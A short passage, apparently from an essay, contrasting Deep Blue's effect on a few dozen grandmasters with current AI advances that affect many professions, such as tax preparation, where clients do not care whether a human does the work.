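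Chess is also a small profession, and another essay in Persuasion notes that Deep Blue's victory directly concerned only a few dozen top grandmasters, whereas the present advances concern everyone. Spectators can support a few dozen players whose work a machine could do better, because they want to know which human is best, but few people who hire a tax preparer care about that.
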